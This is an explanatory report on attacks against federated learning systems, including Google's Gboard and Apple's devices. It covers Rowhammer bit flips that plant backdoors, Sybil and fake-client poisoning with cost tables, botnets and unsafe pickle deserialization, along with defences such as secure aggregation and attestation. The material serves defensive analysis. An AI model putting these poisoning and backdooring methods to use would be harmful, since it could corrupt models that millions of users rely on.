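The simple version of the attack failed because the server's averaging diluted the flips. In one example, the attacker wanted to raise a parameter from 0.064 to 0.913. If one of five clients sends the higher value and the others leave the parameter unchanged, the average rises only to about 0.234. The attacker overcame this by moving each parameter a little further every time the server selected the client. On the image classifier ResNet-18, the backdoor worked 94% of the time after 165 flips over 19 rounds in which the client took part.

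More clients made this attack harder. With 100 clients and 10 selected per round, it took 347 flips and 44 appearances, which would take about 440 rounds on average. With a million clients and 1,000 selected per round, 44 appearances would take about 44,000 rounds, and the larger rounds would dilute each flip further. Norm bounding also weakened the attack when the limit was tight enough. Vuillod and colleagues found a way around most of the limits they tested, but it required about four times as many flips, some in the same parameter during a single round. They consider this unrealistic with Rowhammer.

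If a bit flips in the server's model after averaging, other clients' updates don't dilute the error, and every client selected for the next round receives the damaged model. Training by honest clients may correct a small error over later rounds, but it cannot repair a crashed server or another program's corrupted data.

Yuan and colleagues expect systems with many clients to be more exposed, because many sparse updates can activate the same rows more often. They add that the total number of clients affects the attack only indirectly, through update scheduling. They did not test how honest clients change the result in their simulations, because every simulated client received the disturbance.

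While the memory has spare bandwidth, extra honest clients would not reduce the disturbed clients' activations and could add some of their own. But the formula assumes that the memory has no spare bandwidth, so honest and hostile traffic compete for it. For MobileNetV3 at 0.05%, disturbed clients would then have to send about 46% of all updates to reach 240,000 activations, assuming that honest updates do not activate the same row. The attackers' share would matter again, but because of limited bandwidth rather than averaging.

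### Limitations and defences

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. Real systems usually hide how they combine updates and manage memory, and an agent that cannot see the results of its disturbances might learn much more slowly or fail. The attacker also cannot choose which rows will flip, so the outcome is unpredictable and possibly temporary. Disrupting the server is therefore more plausible than changing a chosen parameter or gaining extra privileges.

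There appears to be no independent replication or published reply. Vuillod and colleagues do not cite the proposal, and they leave tests on real hardware to future work.

Yuan and colleagues suggest defences for both the clients and the server. A client can filter its sensor data or reject recordings and images that look manipulated, though this may slow the device down. The operator can install memory with better error correction or refresh it more often. Refreshing every 32 milliseconds instead of 64 would halve each estimate, and even without counting indices, only MobileNetV3 at 0.05% would still exceed 240,000. They also recommend that operators examine speed optimisations together, because settings that are safe on their own may in combination create a direct path to the same rows.

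Tatar and colleagues proposed a general defence against remote Rowhammer. The server physically separates memory that receives untrusted network data from all other memory, so any bit flips don't reach other data. They tested this with two real applications and found it practical without changes to the applications. In a federated server, the model would also have to be stored outside the exposed memory, or bit flips could still damage it.

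Ordinary secure aggregation would probably stop this attack as well. It masks every parameter, so the server receives a full-length update that hides which parameters changed. For MobileNetV3, that update would be at least 1,000 times as large as one containing only the top 0.1% of values, so far fewer updates would fit into each refresh period.

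## What deployed systems show about who controls the clients

Operators of large federated systems have published how many devices take part, but not how many are hostile. Estimates of the attackers' share, M, therefore have to rely on indirect evidence: how a system admits clients, what it would cost to control many of them, and whether anyone is known to have tried.

### Google's keyboard

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains Gboard's models. Phones no longer compute updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it, and Google's servers run the training inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that hide data from whoever operates the machine and can prove which program they are running. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs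 that may process its data. Only those programs can obtain the decryption key.

Google had used such hardware before to compute statistics about how people use generative AI (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). In the new keyboard system, the hardware replaces the secure aggregation used for some of the earlier models.

Daly and colleagues compare the two systems on a Japanese language model.

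| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone sends | An update | Encrypted training data |
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Phones per round | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Rounds | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Where the limit on each update applies | On the phone | On the server |

During the earlier system's 38 days of training, 35.5 million phones were available, but 20.5 million of them never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times, which favours an attacker who keeps phones charging and connected all day. If 0.01% of the available phones (3,550) had been hostile and all of them had contributed, they would have made up 0.04% of the contributors. The new system gives every upload about the same number of turns, so the same 3,550 phones would be 0.02%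 of its 17.8 million contributors.

The new design also prevents most of what a model poisoner could do. Someone who breaks into a phone can still upload false data, but the server's program computes the update from that data, so the attacker cannot write an update directly or multiply it by 1,000. The phone also does not receive the model during training. The server, rather than the phone, now limits the length of updates, so an altered phone can no longer skip this step. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 5 for the British English model, which is roughly the median length.

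False data remain a threat, and Google's engineers cannot look at the uploads to find them. In principle, the program could check for them inside the protected environment, for instance by applying a robust aggregation rule before releasing the result. That would avoid the usual conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them. Daly and colleagues, whose paper is about protecting users from the operator, do not describe such a check. They note that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

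### Apple's devices

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system. The system admits only devices whose owners have opted in, and each device must supply cryptographic proof that it is genuine, a check called attestation. Google's 2019 design included a similar check. When Apple's devices train a neural network, they add noise to their updates before sending them, to protect privacy.

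In Apple's design, the device decides whether to take part. It downloads a list of tasks, picks one that suits it, and decides at random whether to run it, using a sampling rate set by the server. An altered device could skip the random draw and always take part. If the rate were 1%, such a device would contribute 100 times as often as an honest one, so if 0.01% of all devices were hostile, they would make up about 1% of the participants. The system therefore relies heavily on attestation to keep altered devices out.

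Apple's server removes IP addresses and other identifiers from the results it stores. This protects users but makes it harder to notice that the same device keeps sending bad results.

Paulik and colleagues explain that devices report how much data they hold so that Apple can estimate how many devices are available for a task. Outsiders cannot easily make this estimate. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025), a case study that used Apple's platform, prints the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" where the number of eligible devices should be.

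### What federated learning platforms offer

Most organisations, unlike Google and Apple, do not build their own system. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities, and listed the defences against poisoning each offers. They found none for 11 of the platforms, including WeBank's FATE and ByteDance's FedLearner. The other three, IBM's platform, Flower and Alibaba's FedScope, offer Krum or similar rules. All 14 support plain averaging, which is the only rule listed for five of the industrial platforms.

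Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of the defences that researchers propose and the computation they require. But their table probably understates how well the platforms are protected. Nine of the 11 platforms without a listed defence support differential privacy, which often comes with norm bounding. One of the nine, Google's TensorFlow Federated, also has an optional function, robust_aggregator, that discards extremely large updates and scales down other large ones.

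The survey covers what the software offers, which can differ from what operators use. An operator may leave Krum switched off or add its own defence. Six of the 14 platforms are only research simulators, so their lack of defences exposes no real users. The survey leaves out NVIDIA FLARE, a framework for training across organisations.

### Why a count of clients is not a count of people

In a Sybil attack, one person joins a system under many identities. For example, 200 of a server's 1,000 clients may be programs on a single computer. An attack that requires many clients may therefore not require many people to cooperate.

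Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that an attack can succeed with very few identities. They had ten honest clients, each with images of only one digit, train a model to read handwritten digits. They added one or two fake clients with images of 1s labelled as 7s. All clients took part in all 3,000 rounds.

| | No fake clients | One fake client | Two fake clients |
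|---|---|---|---|
| 1s read correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0% |
| 1s read as 7s | 0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Other digits read correctly | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two fake clients were enough because only one of the ten honest clients had any 1s to train on. Adding honest clients with other digits would not have helped much, for the same reason that backdoors for rare inputs are hard to dilute. With 1,000 honest clients, 100 of them with 1s, the attacker would have needed about 200 fake clients to outnumber those 100 two to one. Creating 200 identities is hardly more work than creating two if the server does not check them.

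Fung and colleagues also introduced FoolsGold, the defence that gives less weight to clients with similar updates. It assumes that updates from honest clients differ more from one another than updates from one person's fake clients do, and it needs no estimate of the number of attackers. But it does not work with secure aggregation, and it can't detect an attacker who controls only one client, because no other client sends similar updates.

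When attackers create fake clients, the published share of malicious clients can also understate how much of the system they control. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 clients and describes 40% of them as malicious. Each of those 20 clients also creates five fake ones, so the attacker controls 120 of 150 identities, or 80%. In the paper's mildest setting, 4% of the original clients are malicious, but the attacker still controls 12 of 60 identities, or 20%.

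### Fake clients with a little real data

Fake clients have no genuine data, so their operator knows little about what honest updates look like. *Fake or Compromised?* tests whether taking over a few real clients makes up for this. The mixed attacker, who controls both kinds of client, copies the data on the real ones, trains an image generator on it and gives the generated images to the fake ones. The attacker then uses these images to design updates that the server's rule will accept.

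The comparison assumes that control of a hacked device costs $1 and only one device in 100 has the target app and real data on it, so an attacker must buy control of 100 devices to get one genuine client. The table shows results for small photographs, with about 1,000 honest clients before the attack, 25 clients selected per round and the median as the server's rule. Attackers make up 20% of all clients in every row. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

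| Type of attacker | Real clients taken over | Fake clients added | Assumed cost | Best accuracy the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Mixed | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Mixed | 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| Mixed | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

With one real client, the mixed attacker did nearly as much damage as an attacker who had compromised 200 clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. The differences were smaller under norm bounding with 10% of clients hostile. There, the model reached 52.5% accuracy against fake clients, 49.5% against a mixed attacker with one real client, and 41.7% against 100 compromised clients.

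The prices are assumptions based on hacked cameras and routers. The comparison also applies only to systems that let outsiders add hundreds of clients. *Fake or Compromised?* treats this as impossible for well-protected systems such as Gboard and Siri, but plausible for federated learning built on less secure third-party software or among the users of a social network with many fake accounts. In such systems, the cost of breaking into devices gives little protection, because an attacker needs to break into only a few.

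### What it would cost to control many phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a serious operator keeps fake clients out. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix its attestation before using federated learning. The attacker then needs real devices, and can buy phones at about $25 each and remove their software restrictions, rent access to an existing botnet (a network of hacked devices), or build a new one by compromising a popular app or software component.

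Running the attack costs more. The attacker has to evade anti-malware software and Android's tampering checks, and may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app and its training tasks change. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with this much access to phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords, committing bank or advertising fraud, or demanding ransoms.

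The price of phones alone is less of an obstacle than it first appears. The table shows how many phones, at $25 each, an attacker would have to add to an honest population. The first population is the smallest in Xu and colleagues' list, the second is the number of phones available for the Japanese model, and the third is roughly the number of Gboard installations.

| Honest phones | For a 0.01% share | For a 1% share |
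|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 80 phones, $2,000 | 8,100 phones, $200,000 |
| 35.5 million | 3,550 phones, $89,000 | 359,000 phones, $9 million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million | 10.1 million phones, $250 million |

The cost of controlling a given share of clients grows with the population, but for a small language, 0.01% costs about as much as a good laptop, and a company could afford 1%. These figures leave out staff, electricity and the work of making thousands of phones look ordinary. Data poisoning requires less of that work, because an attacker who only types false text into unaltered phones does not have to defeat attestation.

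The argument that a botnet has better uses applies to criminals who want money. It applies less to a competitor who wants to make the model worse or a government that wants a particular backdoor. Someone who already runs a botnet for fraud could also rent out the same phones for poisoning, though the engineering costs would remain.

### Whether existing botnets could join

In July 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, an Android botnet that had infected more than ten million devices, many of them television boxes. That is more than the 8.5 million phones that contributed to the Japanese model under the earlier system.

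But few of those devices could have joined Gboard's training, because they ran the open-source version of Android without Google's certification or security protections. An app can use Google's attestation service, Play Integrity, to check whether it is running on a certified device, so a system that required certification would reject them. A television box also has little typed text to train on, although an attacker could invent some. BadBox 2.0 is therefore poor evidence that attackers could control a large share of Gboard's clients. It is more worrying for a federated system that trains on televisions, cameras or other cheap devices without checking them.

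Even on certified phones, attestation can show only that a phone is genuine and that its software appears unaltered, not that the text on it came from an honest user or that 1,000 phones belong to 1,000 people. A phone could pass attestation while malware enters false text through the ordinary keyboard, because such malware may leave the training software intact.

Attestation can cover the training program as well. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which can run a client's training inside protected hardware so that the server can verify the code before accepting an update. This stops clients from making up updates without running the training code, but they can still train on false data.

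### One flaw in many clients

Millions of clients run the same app, with the same software components. If one component has a flaw that lets an attacker control the app, every phone with that version is vulnerable. Estimates such as 0.01% are instead based on an attacker taking over phones one by one.

If 40% of a system's phones have a faulty version that an attacker can exploit remotely, the share of phones the attacker controls could rise from almost nothing to 40% within days. The share would be the same with one million phones or one hundred million, because new phones run the same software as the old ones. The cost per phone would be far below $25, since the attacker has to find the flaw only once. BadBox 2.0 grew partly in this way, through malware installed before the devices reached buyers.

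Shejwalkar and colleagues list a compromised app or software component as one way to build a botnet, but they consider it expensive. They say someone who works on the app could more plausibly reach 10% or more of the clients. Such an insider could probably control the server too, and so would not need to poison the model through clients. That may be true of an employee at the company that runs the training. It is less clear for someone who maintains a small component used by many apps, because that person can change what runs on the phones without access to the server.

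Attestation may not help, because a phone with the faulty version is running exactly the software its maker released. Operators can limit the damage by releasing new versions to a few phones first and by excluding versions with known flaws. Apple's system can already restrict a task to certain device types and operating-system versions. These measures work only if someone discovers the flaw before the attacker finishes.

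### Flaws in the server's own software

A client may be able to attack the server without influencing the average if the server's software mishandles its messages. The client sends its update as a string of bytes, and the server rebuilds the original object from them. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry instructions as well as numbers, so a server that opens a pickle file from an untrusted client may run whatever code the client has put there.

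NVIDIA fixed a flaw of this kind in NVIDIA FLARE in 2022. The flaw, CVE-2022-34668, affected versions before 2.1.4. An attacker with network access to the software and no special privileges could potentially run code on the machine or make it stop working. Version 2.1.2 had already fixed two related flaws, one in how the framework loaded configuration files and the other in how it handled security credentials.

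The general remedy is to use formats that can carry only data, and to check the size and type of every value before using it. An operator can also give the part of the server that reads messages as few privileges as possible. Robust aggregation does not help, because the attack happens when the server reads the message, before it combines any updates.

NVIDIA FLARE mainly serves organisations that know one another. Daly and colleagues cite its use for fraud detection with payment data. Such a system has few clients, but each additional one could exploit a flaw of this kind. The same risk exists in Google's new system, where the program that trains the model also interprets the data that phones upload. The protected hardware hides those data from the operator but does not make the program safe against a malformed upload.

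These flaws existed in released software, so they are stronger evidence than the proposed attack on server memory. However, a published flaw does not show that anyone used it against a working federated system.

### Why a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

There appears to be no public report of clients poisoning a deployed federated model. This could mean that such attacks are too expensive or not worth the trouble, or that some have happened but nobody noticed or disclosed them.

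Google would probably have noticed crude sabotage, because it tests its keyboard models on real users before release. In one test that Daly and colleagues describe, each version of the model ran on 3.5 million devices while Google measured typing speed and how often people corrected its suggestions. Such a test would catch a model that had stopped working, but it could miss a slight loss of accuracy or a backdoor for one rare phrase, which hardly anyone in the test would type.

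Privacy protections also remove the records that an investigator would need. Apple strips identifiers from stored results. In Google's new system, the keys that decrypt the uploads expire after a set time, such as 30 days, and after that even an authorised program cannot examine the data. If someone found a backdoor a year later, nobody could trace it to the phones it came from.

Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they do find. Suppose an operator detects one attack in ten and makes half of those public. Each attack then has a 5% chance of becoming known, so after 20 attacks there would still be about a 36% chance that the public had heard of none. The detection and disclosure rates here are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.
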